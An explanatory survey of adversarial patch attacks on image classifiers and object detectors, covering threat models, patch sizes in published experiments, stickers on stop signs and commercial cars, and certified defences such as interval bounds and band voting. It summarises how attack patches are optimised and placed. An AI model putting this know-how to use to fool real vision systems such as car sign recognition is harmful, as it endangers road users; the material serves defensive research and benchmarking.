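# Adversarial patch attacks on image classifiers: the threat model, the patch sizes used in evaluations, and how defences are benchmarked

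## What is an adversarial patch attack, and what is the attacker allowed to do?

An adversarial patch attack makes an image-recognition system give a wrong answer by replacing one small region of the picture with a pattern the attacker designed. The pattern may be a sticker on a road sign, which a camera photographs along with the sign, or a block of pixels pasted into an image file. The rest of the picture is unchanged. Researchers have studied these attacks since 2017, mainly against image classifiers. Since 2019, some defences have come with a mathematical proof that, on a given image, no patch up to a stated size can change the answer.

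An image classifier is a function $f$ that takes an image $x$, represented as an array of numbers, and returns a label $f(x)$ from a fixed list ("banana", "toaster" and so on). A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 numbers, three per pixel. Each test image has a correct label $y$. The attacker wants an image $x'$ with $f(x') \neq y$, although the object in the picture has not changed.

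Without some limit the task is trivial, since the attacker could submit a picture of something else. Most earlier research let the attacker alter every pixel, but none by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$, written $\|x - x'\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, so a person would see no difference. A patch attacker can alter only a few pixels, but can change them by any amount. A person looking at the result will usually notice the patch.

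### Where the idea came from

In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues photographed a banana on a table and gave the picture to VGG16, a standard network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network classified the picture as "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put a printed sticker on the table, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

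To make such a sticker, they pasted a trial patch into a random training image at a random position, angle and scale, computed the probability that the network gave to "toaster", adjusted the patch's pixels to raise it, and repeated. In symbols, they looked for the patch $p$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr(\text{toaster} \mid A(p,x,l,t))\right],$$

where $A$ applies the rotation and scaling $t$ to the patch and pastes it into image $x$ at location $l$. Because the average runs over many images and locations, the finished patch works in scenes that the attacker has never seen, and anyone can print a copy. As for subtlety, Brown and colleagues thought that attackers might have little use for it. Many systems run with nobody checking each input, and a person who did notice the sticker might take it for art.

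Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, arrived at a similar attack with a different purpose. They printed nothing. They wanted to know whether a small visible disturbance, well away from the main object, could still mislead Inception v3, another ImageNet network. Their squares measured 42 by 42 pixels on images of 299 by 299, about 2% of the area, and in the first experiments sat near the corners. A patch that they optimised for one image and one position was brittle: moving it by a single pixel brought back the original label. When they trained over 100 images and random positions instead, much as Brown and colleagues had, they got patches that kept working when moved. (How often patches succeed depends heavily on their size.)

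The two groups disagreed about why patches work. Brown and colleagues suggested that a classifier, having to pick one label for a scene with several objects, learns to pick the most salient one, and that the patch is more salient than any real object. Karmon and colleagues tested this by computing which pixel changes would undo the misclassification. Much of the required change lay outside the patch, and in some images very little of it was inside. They show this for only a few images, so the evidence is only suggestive, but a defence that looks for the patch among the most influential pixels may be looking in the wrong place.

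### The attack set

A threat model is the statement of what the attacker can change, where, how much, and with what knowledge. For patches it has a compact form, which appears almost unchanged from paper to paper; this version follows Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*. Let $P$ be a grid the size of the image, with 1s in one square block and 0s elsewhere, and let $\mathbb{P}$ be the collection of all the blocks that the attacker may use. The attack set of an image $x$ is

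$$\mathbb{A}(x) = \{(J-P)\odot x + P\odot z \;:\; P\in\mathbb{P},\ z \text{ any image}\},$$

where $J$ is a grid of 1s and $\odot$ multiplies two grids entry by entry. The first term keeps the original picture outside the block, and the second fills the block with whatever the attacker likes. The attacker wins if $\mathbb{A}(x)$ contains a single image that the classifier gets wrong.

In a toy image of 6 by 6 pixels, a 2-by-2 patch covers 4 of the 36 pixels, or 11%. The patch's top-left corner can sit in any of 5 rows and 5 columns, so there are 25 positions. (In general, an n-by-n patch has $(m-n+1)^2$ positions on an m-by-m image.) If every pixel is either black or white, each position has $2^4 = 16$ possible fillings, which gives 400 combinations of position and filling. Many of these produce the same image, since a patch at any of four positions can flip the same central pixel alone.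 Without duplicates, the attack set has 272 images, including the original. A computer could run the classifier on all 272 to check whether any patch changes its prediction.

A defender cannot check every possible patch on a real image. A 32-by-32 patch on a 224-by-224 image covers 2% of the area and has 193 × 193 = 37,249 possible positions, which a computer can enumerate. But its contents are 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, and no computer could list all $256^{3072}$ combinations. Most of the proofs in this field therefore go through the positions one by one, hiding or isolating the region at each so that its contents do not affect the result.

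### The usual assumptions, and whom they favour

Most published work on certified defences assumes that the attacker can place one square patch anywhere on the image, with any content, up to a size the defender fixes in advance. The attacker knows the model and the defence completely, but can only alter the inputs to the trained classifier.

Being free to place the patch anywhere helps the attacker, because the defender cannot know where it will be. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the first certified defence against patches, also tested a weaker attacker who could use only the corners of the image. Even this attacker broke two earlier defences. The patch may also cover the object itself. In some test images the object is small enough for the patch to hide it completely, and no defence can be expected to recover the label from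 those images.

The attacker can also put any content in the patch, which normally means any valid pixel values. The patch need not look natural, resemble anything or survive printing. It can be tailored to one image and one position, which makes this attacker stronger than the one with the toaster sticker, whose patch had to work in unknown scenes. Karmon and colleagues also tried pixel values outside the valid range and succeeded more often with them, but Chiang and colleagues and their successors keep to the valid range.

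The third concession to the attacker is full knowledge, because defences that looked good against an attacker who ignored them have failed against one who took them into account. This concession does not weaken a defence with a proof, since the proof covers every image in $\mathbb{A}(x)$, however cleverly the attacker searches for one.

The remaining assumptions help the defender. Researchers restrict the attacker to one patch partly for convenience. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes defending against a single square patch at an unknown position as an open research question that is already extremely hard, and uses this as its main setting to allow comparison with earlier work. *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, a 2023 survey by Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, lists this setting among the field's limitations because a capable attacker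 in the physical world might use several patches, and a patch on a road sign grows in the picture as the car approaches.

Chiang and colleagues point out that a proof against square patches also covers every shape that fits inside the square, because the attacker may leave some of the square's pixels unchanged. The proof does not cover a long thin strip of the same area.

The upper limit on patch size is the most important assumption. The defender chooses this limit before any attack and usually builds the defence around it. The guarantee no longer holds if the real patch is larger, and nothing physically prevents an attacker from printing a larger one. Xiang and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that defences against faint whole-image changes also need to know in advance how large a change to expect. This is true, but it mostly shows that the two fields share a weakness.

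Finally, the attack happens only at test time. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes adversarial attacks, which take place when the finished model is running, from backdoors, which an attacker implants during training. Patch research assumes that nobody has tampered with the training data or the network's weights, so the function $f$ stays fixed while the attacker searches for an input that it misclassifies.

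### Proof and test

A defender wants to know the classifier's accuracy under the worst allowed attack, which is the share of test images that stay correctly labelled whatever patch the attacker chooses. Computing this exactly is intractable for a real network, so researchers look for upper and lower bounds instead.

One way to evaluate a defence is to run an attack and count the images that are still classified correctly. Empirical defences are supported only by this kind of test. The count is an upper bound on the true figure, because a better attack might cause more errors, and the true figure can be much lower. Chiang and colleagues tested Local Gradients Smoothing, a 2019 defence that dampens the parts of an image where pixel values change sharply. Against a standard attack with patches of 42 by 42 pixels, about 2% of the image, accuracy was 78%. It fell to 14% under an adaptive attack,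 which takes the smoothing step into account.

The other is to prove, image by image, that no attack in the allowed set succeeds. A defence that can do this for at least some images is called a certified defence. The share of images with a proof is a lower bound on the true accuracy under attack, so no future attack within the threat model can push accuracy below it. Certification is sound but incomplete. An image without a certificate may still be robust, because the proof method may have been too crude to show it.

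### Recovery, detection and the two accuracies

Certified recovery is the stronger of the two guarantees. It means that the defended classifier $g$ returns the correct label on every patched version of the image and cannot abstain, so $g(x') = y$ for all $x'$ in $\mathbb{A}(x)$. Papers report clean accuracy, which is the share of unpatched test images that $g$ labels correctly, and certified accuracy, which is the share that $g$ labels correctly and for which the guarantee is also proven at the declared patch size.

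Here are ten imaginary test images, with a recovery defence and one particular attack:

| Images | Label without a patch | Proof at the declared size | The attack we happened to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | correct | yes | fails, as it must |
| 6 | correct | no | fails |
| 7 and 8 | correct | no | succeeds |
| 9 and 10 | wrong | does not count | not needed |

Clean accuracy is 80% and certified accuracy is 50%. Accuracy under the attack is 60%, so the true worst case is either 50% or 60%, depending on whether any patch can defeat image 6. Certified accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because only correctly classified images can be certified. In 2026 experiments by Zhou and colleagues, a recovery defence called PatchCURE had a clean accuracy of 81.4% on ImageNet and a certified accuracy of 53.4%, with a declared patch of 32 by 32 pixels on 224-by-224 images.

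Certified detection is a weaker guarantee than certified recovery. The defence adds an alarm $w$ to the classifier and guarantees that any patched version with a wrong label triggers it: if $f(x') \neq y$, then $w(x')$ is true. This is easier to prove because the system doesn't have to produce the correct label, and certified accuracies tend to be higher for detection than for recovery. But as Xiang and colleagues note in their survey, an attacker can trigger the alarm every time, and a driverless car has no human who can take over when that happens.

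The definition of detection is also less settled. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes defences that guarantee to catch every wrong label from defences that guarantee only to catch every change of label. The two guarantees differ on images that the classifier already gets wrong. Suppose it misreads a sign warning of a cliff as one that lifts the speed limit, and the defence raises an alarm. An attacker could add a patch that keeps the wrong label and silences the alarm. This would break the first guarantee but not the second, because the label has not changed. Certified accuracy does not measure this difference, because it counts only images that the classifier labels correctly before any patch is added.

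If a detection defence labels the first eight of the ten images correctly but raises the alarm on images 7 and 8 with no patch present, its clean accuracy is 80% if false alarms are ignored and 60% if they count as errors. Both conventions are in use. The survey calls the clean accuracies of three detection papers flawed because they leave false alarms out. The choice of convention matters even more because a defence that always raises the alarm satisfies the definition of certified detection on every image.

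HiCert, the detector in the 2025 paper by Zhou and colleagues, shows how much clean accuracy can fall when false alarms count as errors. In one setting, on ImageNet with patches of 32 by 32 pixels on 224-by-224 images, it has a clean accuracy of 82.5% and a certified accuracy of 82.0%, but it also raises an alarm on 48.6% of the correctly labelled clean images. If those count as errors, clean accuracy drops to about 42%, so the first two figures are misleading on their own. Zhou and colleagues report the false alarms in full and argue that a safety-critical system should accept them.

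### What a certificate covers

A certified accuracy of 50% is measured on a particular labelled test set, so the user of the system cannot tell from it whether the next image is safe.

One reason is that the usual check requires the correct label. It has to show that every patched version of an image gets that label, and nobody has supplied one for a new image. The certification procedure in *PatchDEMUX* (2025), a defence for classifiers that give an image several labels at once, takes the true label as an input and is used only for evaluation. Xiang and colleagues say that certified accuracy estimates how robust PatchCleanser will be in use, and that they do not aim to guarantee the label of any individual image in the wild. The estimate also assumes that the images in use resemble those in the test set. In the toy example, somebody with an eleventh image of the same kind could expect roughly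 even odds that it is one of the provable ones, but could not tell whether it is.

The other reason is that a certificate starts from a clean image and covers what an attacker could turn it into, whereas an image that arrives in use may already carry a patch. If $\hat{x}$ is a patched version of a clean image $x$, then $x$ is also a patched version of $\hat{x}$, because restoring the original pixels changes only one region. So if the defence could prove that its answer stays the same over all of $\mathbb{A}(\hat{x})$, it would have to give that same answer on $x$. The answer could still be wrong, because the defence may misclassify $x$ too. This condition is also hard to meet. In *MRCert*, Zhou and colleagues prove that earlier recovery defences based on masking can never meet it for a certified image once a patch has fooled the underlying classifier.

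## How large a patch does an attacker need?

A certificate is useful only if the declared patch size is at least as large as the patch an attacker uses. Published estimates of the size needed range from one pixel to more than a third of the image, mostly because researchers have studied attackers with different aims. Some attackers know the exact image and can tailor the patch to it, while others want a universal patch that works on many images. A printed patch also has to work despite changes in angle, distance and light. A targeted attack, which must produce a particular wrong label such as "toaster", is harder than an untargeted attack, which can produce any wrong label.

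### One known image

On very small images, changing one pixel can be enough. Karmon and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Su, Vargas and Sakurai on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Changing a single pixel, 0.1% of the area, could produce a wrong label on about 70% of the images, and a wrong label chosen by the attacker on 20% to 30%.

In *Minority Reports Defense*, McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020) measured how the success rate of targeted attacks grows with patch size. They used 28-by-28-pixel grey images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion MNIST), and tried every patch position on each image. The target was always a label to which the network assigned a very low probability. On 100 digits, a 4-by-4 patch (2% of the area) succeeded on 19% of the images, a 6-by-6 patch (5%) on 45% and an 8-by-8 patch (8%) on 80%. Clothing was easier to attack,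 with success rates on 300 images of 27% at 4 by 4, 50% at 5 by 5 (3% of the area) and 60% at 6 by 6. McCoyd and colleagues had trained these networks on partly hidden images, which may have made them somewhat harder to fool.

The attack's success depended largely on where the attacker placed the patch. On images where a 6-by-6 patch could fool the digit network, it did so at an average of 41 of the 529 possible positions.

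These percentages do not carry over to larger images. A 2% patch on an MNIST image gives the attacker 16 grey values to set, while Karmon and colleagues' 42-by-42 patch, which also covers 2% of its image, contains 5,292 colour values. With patches tailored to one image and one position, they got the label they wanted in 91% of attempts and some wrong label in 98%. However, they allowed pixel values outside the valid range in these experiments, so the rates do not apply to the usual threat model.

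A targeted attack on a known image almost always works with a large patch and valid pixel values. In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) used patches of 84 by 84 pixels on 224-by-224 ImageNet photographs, 14% of the area. Their attack made each of four networks label more than 99% of the images "toaster". They designed these digital patches to blend in, and 28 volunteers who compared patched images with clean ones picked out the patched one only 4.2% of the time. Like other patch attacks, theirs gets weaker as the patch shrinks.

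### One patch for many images

A universal patch has to be larger. Brown and colleagues pasted their toaster patch at random positions in 400 random ImageNet photographs for each of a range of sizes, and plotted the success rate. Karmon and colleagues estimated from the graph that the patch must cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time, even when the attacker has full access to the networks. A patch disguised as a tie-dye peace sign must cover about 35%. On a 224-by-224-pixel image, these areas are squares about 71 and 133 pixels wide.

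Karmon and colleagues had more success with smaller patches. Their universal patches, again covering 2% of the image but with valid pixel values, produced the chosen label on 74.1% of test images and some wrong label on 78.9%. But their task was easier because they attacked only one network, didn't rotate or rescale the patch, and in this test always put it in the bottom right corner. Results also varied widely by target label. Patches aimed at "baseball" raised that label's probability above 0.9 for most kinds of image, while the average probability for "volcano" patches stayed below 0.5 for every kind.

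Both of these results assume that the attacker can study the network under attack. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) tested attacks without that access. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues published ten patches, each aimed at a different label, so that other researchers could test a classifier without creating their own. Each patch measures 50 by 50 pixels on a 224-by-224 image, or 5% of the area. They designed the patches against three networks (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet) and pasted each one into 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with random shifts and rotations.

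The patches produced the intended label on 26% to 61% of the images for the three networks used to design them, but on only 2% to 11% for three other ordinary networks, GoogLeNet, MobileNet and Inception v3. Accuracy on those other networks still fell considerably, for example from 74% to 54% for MobileNet. So at this size, an attacker with no access to the network can rarely choose the label but can often cause a wrong one. The accuracy of one large network, trained on far more data than the others, fell only from 84% to 77%.

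### The best position and a random position

Pintor and colleagues chose patch positions at random. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, asked how much an attacker gains by choosing the position well. They used the ten ImageNet-Patch patterns without rotation, at 50 by 50, 25 by 25 and 10 by 10 pixels. They planned to paste every pattern into all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, at 224 by 224 pixels, on a grid with a two-pixel step. At each position they recorded the label and confidence given by ResNet-50, a standard network. They call the dataset PatchMap.

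An attack counts as a success here if a correctly labelled image gets any other label, so the test is untargeted even though Pintor and colleagues designed the patterns for particular labels. Kimhi and colleagues give success at the best position for two of the ten patterns, those aimed at "plate" and "electric guitar". The table sets these rates beside the ones they measured on the same network at a random position and at a fixed one. (The fixed position is the best of four preset offsets from the centre.)

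| Patch side on a 224-by-224 image | Patch area | Some position works (plate / guitar) | One random position (plate / guitar) | Fixed position (plate / guitar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels | 5.0% | 84% / 94% | 39% / 32% | 32% / 27% |
| 25 pixels | 1.2% | 79% / 82% | 19% / 19% | 15% / 16% |
| 10 pixels | 0.2% | 69% / 71% | – | – |

For the smallest patch, the attack succeeded 18% of the time at a random position and 14% at the fixed position, but these figures come from a different network, ResNet-18.

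The first column of rates counts an image if the patch works at even one of thousands of positions, while the other two use a single position per image. With the 50-by-50 plate pattern on ResNet-50, 68% of the images withstand the patch at the fixed position, but only 16% do after a search over the whole grid. The 16% is the relevant figure, since the usual threat model lets the attacker put the patch anywhere. It still overstates the classifier's robustness, because the attacker in that model can also redesign the pattern for each image and position, which Kimhi and colleagues did not do.

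Testing patches at a single position can even rank them in the wrong order. The plate pattern scores higher than the guitar pattern at a random position (39% against 32%) but lower at the best position (84% against 94%).

Kimhi and colleagues tried to find a good position for the patch without access to the classifier. They used a second network to mark which pixels belong to an object, then placed the patch over the most confidently marked area. This raised success for the large plate pattern from 39% to 46%, still far below the 84% reached at the best position. An attacker can get the whole gain by running the classifier thousands of times on one image, but this isn't possible for someone with a printed sticker and an unknown camera.

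The paper's 10-by-10 patch covers 100 of the image's 50,176 pixels, or 0.2%, not the roughly 2% that the paper twice states. A 2% patch would measure about 32 by 32. Because 2% is a common declared size for certified defences, a reader might take the 69% and 71% as results for that size. They are for a patch with a tenth of that area, so an undefended classifier is more vulnerable than the paper suggests.

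The best-position rates are less certain than they look. The full plan would need about 19 billion runs of the network, but Kimhi and colleagues report making 110 million. They say they dropped positions where the patch would stick out of the frame, but that removes only about a fifth of the grid. With three patch sizes each, 110 million runs would cover about 3,700 of the 500,000 combinations of image and pattern. The rates therefore probably rest on a few thousand images at most, although that would still be plenty to establish a gap of 45 points or more.

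The other doubt is whether the patch's pattern causes the wrong label. With thousands of tries per image, a borderline picture may change its label when almost anything covers the right spot, and shrinking a 50-pixel pattern to 10 pixels must destroy much of its detail. A plain grey square might cause some of the same errors. This matters for explaining the attack, but a defender has to deal with the wrong label either way.

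### Stickers on real objects

Printing makes the attack harder. Dutta and Zhang's patches nearly always succeeded as digital images, but worked about 70% of the time when printed and photographed from various viewpoints. Brown and colleagues tried their printed patch on a phone app whose network they had not studied. It had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

In 2016, Sharif and colleagues fooled a face-recognition system with patterned eyeglass frames, an early physical attack that relied more on position than on size. Karmon and colleagues point out that the frames sit around the eyes, which are among the most informative parts of a face.

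There are measured patch sizes for road signs. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, built a benchmark from 14,651 signs in real street photographs. Their software draws a patch onto each sign in the photograph, matching the sign's tilt and lighting. They checked this method against 44 pairs of photographs showing real signs with and without a printed patch. The attacks target object detectors, which find and label the objects in a scene, rather than classifiers in the strict sense.

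Hingun and colleagues gave patch sizes in inches, using the standard American dimensions of each traffic sign. Their smallest patch is 10 by 10 inches, the medium is 10 by 20, and the largest is two 10-by-20 patches. On a stop sign 36 inches across, these cover about 9%, 19% and 37% of the surface. Hingun and colleagues say that two well-known experiments with stickers on stop signs, by Eykholt and colleagues in 2018 and Zhao and colleagues in 2019, used patches close to the largest size.

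The same sticker takes up a tiny share of the full photograph. The benchmark's images measure 1,536 by 2,048 pixels by default. If a stop sign takes up 9,216 pixels, the same area as a 96-by-96 square, the smallest patch covers about 0.03% of the image and the largest about 0.1%. But a classifier would normally receive a picture cropped to the sign. In a tight crop resized to 224 by 224 pixels, the 10-inch patch would be about 62 pixels wide and cover nearly 8% of the area. A certificate for 32-by-32-pixel patches on that crop would apply to a sticker about 5 inches wide.

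The attacker in these tests had full access to the detector, but had to use the same patch on every sign of a given type. The table shows how often three detectors missed a sign or gave it the wrong label. The rates are averages over 100 types of sign, while the shares are for the stop sign.

| Patch | Share of a 36-inch stop sign | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4% | 19% | 14% |
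| One of 10 by 10 inches | 9% | 15% | 34% | 32% |
| One of 10 by 20 inches | 19% | 22% | 43% | 35% |
| Two of 10 by 20 inches | 37% | 50% | 73% | 63% |

Only the largest patch made the detectors fail on half the signs or more. Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches on road signs are less dangerous than earlier work suggested, and they blame unrealistic tests for part of the difference. In a version with 11 broad classes of sign, they compared the real photographs with a common shortcut, pasting an artificial picture of a sign onto various backgrounds. Against Faster R-CNN, the smallest patch succeeded on 73% of the artificial signs and 39% of the real ones. Lighting accounted for a large part of this gap. When they stopped matching the patch to the light in the scene, success rose by 14 percentage points on Faster R-CNN and 23 on YOLOF.

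This conclusion applies to an attacker who uses one patch for each type of sign. An attacker who could tailor the patch to each sign in each photograph would do better. On a Faster R-CNN that Hingun and colleagues had trained to resist patches, tailoring raised the smallest patch's success rate from 5% to 16%.

### Signs and commercial cars

Tests on commercial cars have given mixed results. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled one car's sign recognition in real driving conditions. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested more cars and had much less success in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025.

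Wang and colleagues tested whether stickers could hide stop signs and 25-mph speed limit signs from four recent car models, driven at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a parking structure. They recreated three published sticker attacks and prepared each one against two publicly available detectors, since the cars' own software is secret. Together with the signs each car could read, this made 30 combinations, and they drove each one three times. In 28 combinations, the car showed the sign correctly every time. In the other two, which both involved the stop sign and the same car model, the attack worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for detectors the attacker could not study. Wang and colleagues did not vary the size of the stickers, so their results do not show whether larger ones would have worked better.

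They did find a reason why hiding a sign from a moving car may be harder than fooling a detector on single frames. Three of the four models remembered a sign after seeing it for one second, and kept it in memory until the car had passed the spot, even if the sign had been out of sight for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, the attack has to work during the whole approach. If the approach has $m$ stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and the attack succeeds on stretch $j$ with probability $f_j$, Wang and colleagues estimate the chance of hiding the sign as

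$$\prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j.$$

An attacker with a success chance of $f_j = 50\%$ on each of five stretches has about a 3% chance of succeeding on all of them. An attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that is not there needs to succeed on only one stretch, so the chance is $1-\prod_j(1-f_j)$, or about 97% in the same example.

Wang and colleagues also applied the estimate to outdoor measurements of printed stickers, this time for attacks with full access to the detector. One attack hid a stop sign in 57% of frames on average. It worked almost every time at 20 to 30 metres but only 10% of the time at 5 to 10 metres, although the sticker looks larger at the shorter distance. Its estimated success against a car with memory was 6.6%. This estimate multiplies the success rates for the stretches as if they were independent, which probably makes it too low, because a sticker that works at one distance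 is likely to work a little closer.

Memory cannot fully explain the cars' resistance. The one car model without it showed the stop sign correctly in all six of its combinations, and the model that the stickers fooled was one of the three with memory. The cars may have resisted simply because patches designed against one network often fail on another, as the ImageNet-Patch results suggest.

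## How can voting over small views of an image prove a prediction safe?

To prove a prediction safe against patches of a chosen size, a defender must show that no patch of that size can change it, whatever the patch contains and wherever it is placed. The oldest method tracks how much a patch could change each number inside the network. Most later methods classify many small pieces of the image separately, then count how many of those classifications a patch could change.

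### Bounds on every number in the network

Chiang and colleagues built the first certified patch defence on interval bound propagation, a technique from earlier work on faint changes to the whole image. The method starts with one patch position. A pixel under the patch can take any value from 0 to 1, so its interval is [0, 1]. Every other pixel keeps its actual value, which is an interval of zero width. The method then calculates, layer by layer, an interval for each number the network computes, and that number must fall within it.

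Most layers of a neural network do one of two things. Some compute weighted sums, $z' = Wz + a$. If the inputs lie between $\underline{z}$ and $\overline{z}$, the outputs must lie between

$$W\,\frac{\overline{z}+\underline{z}}{2} + a - |W|\,\frac{\overline{z}-\underline{z}}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad W\,\frac{\overline{z}+\underline{z}}{2} + a + |W|\,\frac{\overline{z}-\underline{z}}{2},$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Other layers apply an increasing function to each number, such as replacing negative values with 0, and there it is enough to apply the function to both ends of the interval. For example, take a unit that computes $2u - v$, where $u$ is an uncovered pixel with value 0.6 and $v$ is a pixel under the patch. Its output lies between 0.2 and 1.2.

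At the last layer, every label has an interval for its score. If the lowest possible score of the correct label is higher than the highest possible score of every other label, no patch content at this position can change the prediction. The image gets a certificate if it passes this check at every position.

The intervals are always valid but often much too wide, because the method treats the numbers in a layer as if they could vary independently. For example, if two units both copy the covered pixel $v$, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. To limit this excess width, Chiang and colleagues trained the network on the bounds themselves, rewarding a large worst-case gap between the correct label and each other label.

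Training was slow because each step had to cover every position of the patch. A 5-by-5 patch (2.4% of the area) has 784 positions on a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 image. Training small networks on all of them took about 46 hours of GPU time and gave a certified accuracy of 22.0%. With ten random positions per image, training took 0.8 hours and certified accuracy was 18.6%. The shorter training time made it practical to use a larger network, which reached 30.3%. Training that network on all positions would have taken almost 15 days.

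The larger network also lost much of its accuracy on unpatched images. It classified 47.8% of them correctly, although the same design can reach about 89%. Chiang and colleagues judged their method "unlikely to scale to ImageNet", where a patch can be placed in tens of thousands of positions and the networks are far bigger.

### Votes from narrow bands

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposed a defence that needs no bounds on the network's internal values. It shows the classifier one narrow vertical band of the image at a time, with everything else blanked out. After doing this for every position of the band, it returns the label with the most votes. A patch can change only the votes from bands that overlap it.

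The blank area has a code that differs from every real colour, so the network can tell a hidden pixel from a black one. Levine and Feizi train the network on such bands. It votes for each label whose score passes a threshold, so it can abstain on an uninformative band or vote for several labels. A band that runs off the right edge continues at the left edge, so an image $w$ pixels wide has $w$ bands.

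It is easy to count the bands that a patch can touch. A patch of width $m$ whose left edge is at column $c$ covers columns $c$ to $c+m-1$. A band of width $b$ overlaps it if the band starts somewhere between column $c-b+1$ and column $c+m-1$. That leaves

$$\Delta = m + b - 1$$

starting columns. The patch's height does not matter, because every band runs the full height of the image.

Now suppose that label A has $n_A$ votes and its closest rival, B, has $n_B$. In the worst case, all $\Delta$ touched bands had voted for A alone, and the attacker makes them all vote for B alone. A drops to $n_A-\Delta$ and B rises to $n_B+\Delta$. Each touched band therefore shrinks the lead by two votes, and A is certain to stay ahead if

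$$n_A > n_B + 2\Delta.$$

This has to hold for every rival, but checking the one with the most votes is enough.

On a 224-by-224 image with bands 19 pixels wide, a 32-by-32 patch (2% of the area) touches at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of the 224 bands, so the winner needs a lead of about 100 votes. If every band votes for either A or B, a split of 163 to 61 is enough, but at 162 to 62 the lead is exactly 100 and the attacker may be able to force a tie at 112 each.

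Levine and Feizi give a tie to the label that comes first in the list of classes. A lead of exactly 100 is therefore enough if A comes before B in the list, and otherwise A needs 101. Their full condition is

$$n_A \ge \max_{B \neq A}\left[n_B + \mathbf{1}_{A>B}\right] + 2\Delta,$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{A>B}$ is 1 if A comes after B in the list and 0 if it comes before. Later defences usually require a lead above $2\Delta$ in every case, which is slightly stricter and works with any tie rule.

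A lead of 100 is hard to reach when the object is small. An object 60 pixels wide appears in only 78 of the 224 bands, so even if all 78 vote correctly and every other band abstains, the image gets no certificate. Unless bands that show only background also vote for the right label, the object has to span at least 82 columns, more than a third of the image's width.

### Why bands, and how well they worked

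Levine and Feizi's earlier defence, designed for attackers who alter a limited number of scattered pixels, classifies small random sets of pixels and takes a majority vote. It works poorly against patches because scattered pixels are more likely than a compact block to include part of the patch. On an 8-by-8 image with a 3-by-3 patch, four random pixels include part of the patch 46% of the time, compared with 25% for a 2-by-2 block.

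Bands also make the guarantee exact, because a defender can try every one. The older defence has to sample from the roughly $4\times10^{73}$ ways to choose 45 pixels from a 784-pixel MNIST digit, so its guarantee holds only with high probability. On CIFAR-10 with 5-by-5 patches, switching from random sampling to an exact count raised certified accuracy from 50% to 57%.

Square blocks work by the same logic, except that a patch touches $(m+b-1)^2$ blocks instead of $m+b-1$ bands. Levine and Feizi tested both, and bands did better on MNIST and slightly better on CIFAR-10. Bands also take much less computation, because a 224-by-224 image has only 224 of them, compared with 50,176 blocks.

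The option to abstain helped greatly on MNIST, as part of a change that raised certified accuracy from 22% to 53%. Many bands of a handwritten digit are completely black, and a network that must choose a label for them adds arbitrary votes. On photographs, which nearly always have something in every band, the gain was under one percentage point.

With 5-by-5 patches on CIFAR-10, band voting had a certified accuracy of 57.6% and a clean accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 30.3% and 47.8% for interval bounds. Training took 2.5 hours for band voting and 15.4 hours for interval bounds. On MNIST, interval bounds certified more images (60.4% against 52.4%). On ImageNet, band voting had a certified accuracy of only 13.9% and a clean accuracy of 44.6% with 42-by-42 patches, which cover 2% of a 299-by-299 image.

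The patch width $m$ is used only in the final count, so a defender can train one network, collect the votes once, and compute certified accuracy for any number of patch sizes. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the best band width was 4 pixels and did not seem to depend on the patch size.

### Local votes from a single run

Band voting is slow because the network has to run once per band. Clipped BagNet, PatchGuard and BagCert, three defences from 2020 and 2021, get local votes from a single run on the whole image.

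These defences rely on the fact that a convolutional network computes a grid of features, each of which depends on a limited square of pixels called its receptive field. The network averages the evidence from all the features to choose a label. In ResNet-50, the receptive field measures 483 by 483 pixels, which is larger than a whole 224-by-224 image, so a patch can affect most of the features. BagNet is a version of ResNet-50 with smaller filters, which shrink the receptive field to 33, 17 or 9 pixels across.

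Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, give the number of features that a patch can reach along each side of the grid. For a patch $p$ pixels wide, receptive fields $r$ pixels wide and neighbouring features $s$ pixels apart, it is

$$\left\lceil \frac{p+r-1}{s} \right\rceil,$$

rounded up to a whole number. This is the formula for bands, with a division because the features do not start at every pixel. For example, with a 32-pixel patch, 17-pixel receptive fields and a spacing of 8 pixels, the patch reaches at most 6 features per side. That is 36 features out of about 676 on a 224-by-224 image.

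An ordinary network would be vulnerable even if a patch reached only a few features, because a few can be enough to swing the average. Xiang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with patches covering 3% of the pixels, or about 39 by 39 pixels on a 224-by-224 image. The share of features that pointed to a wrong label rose from 60% to 84%, but the share of wrong final answers reached 99.9%, because the patches produced a few extremely large values that dominated the average. A defence must therefore also limit how much each feature can contribute.

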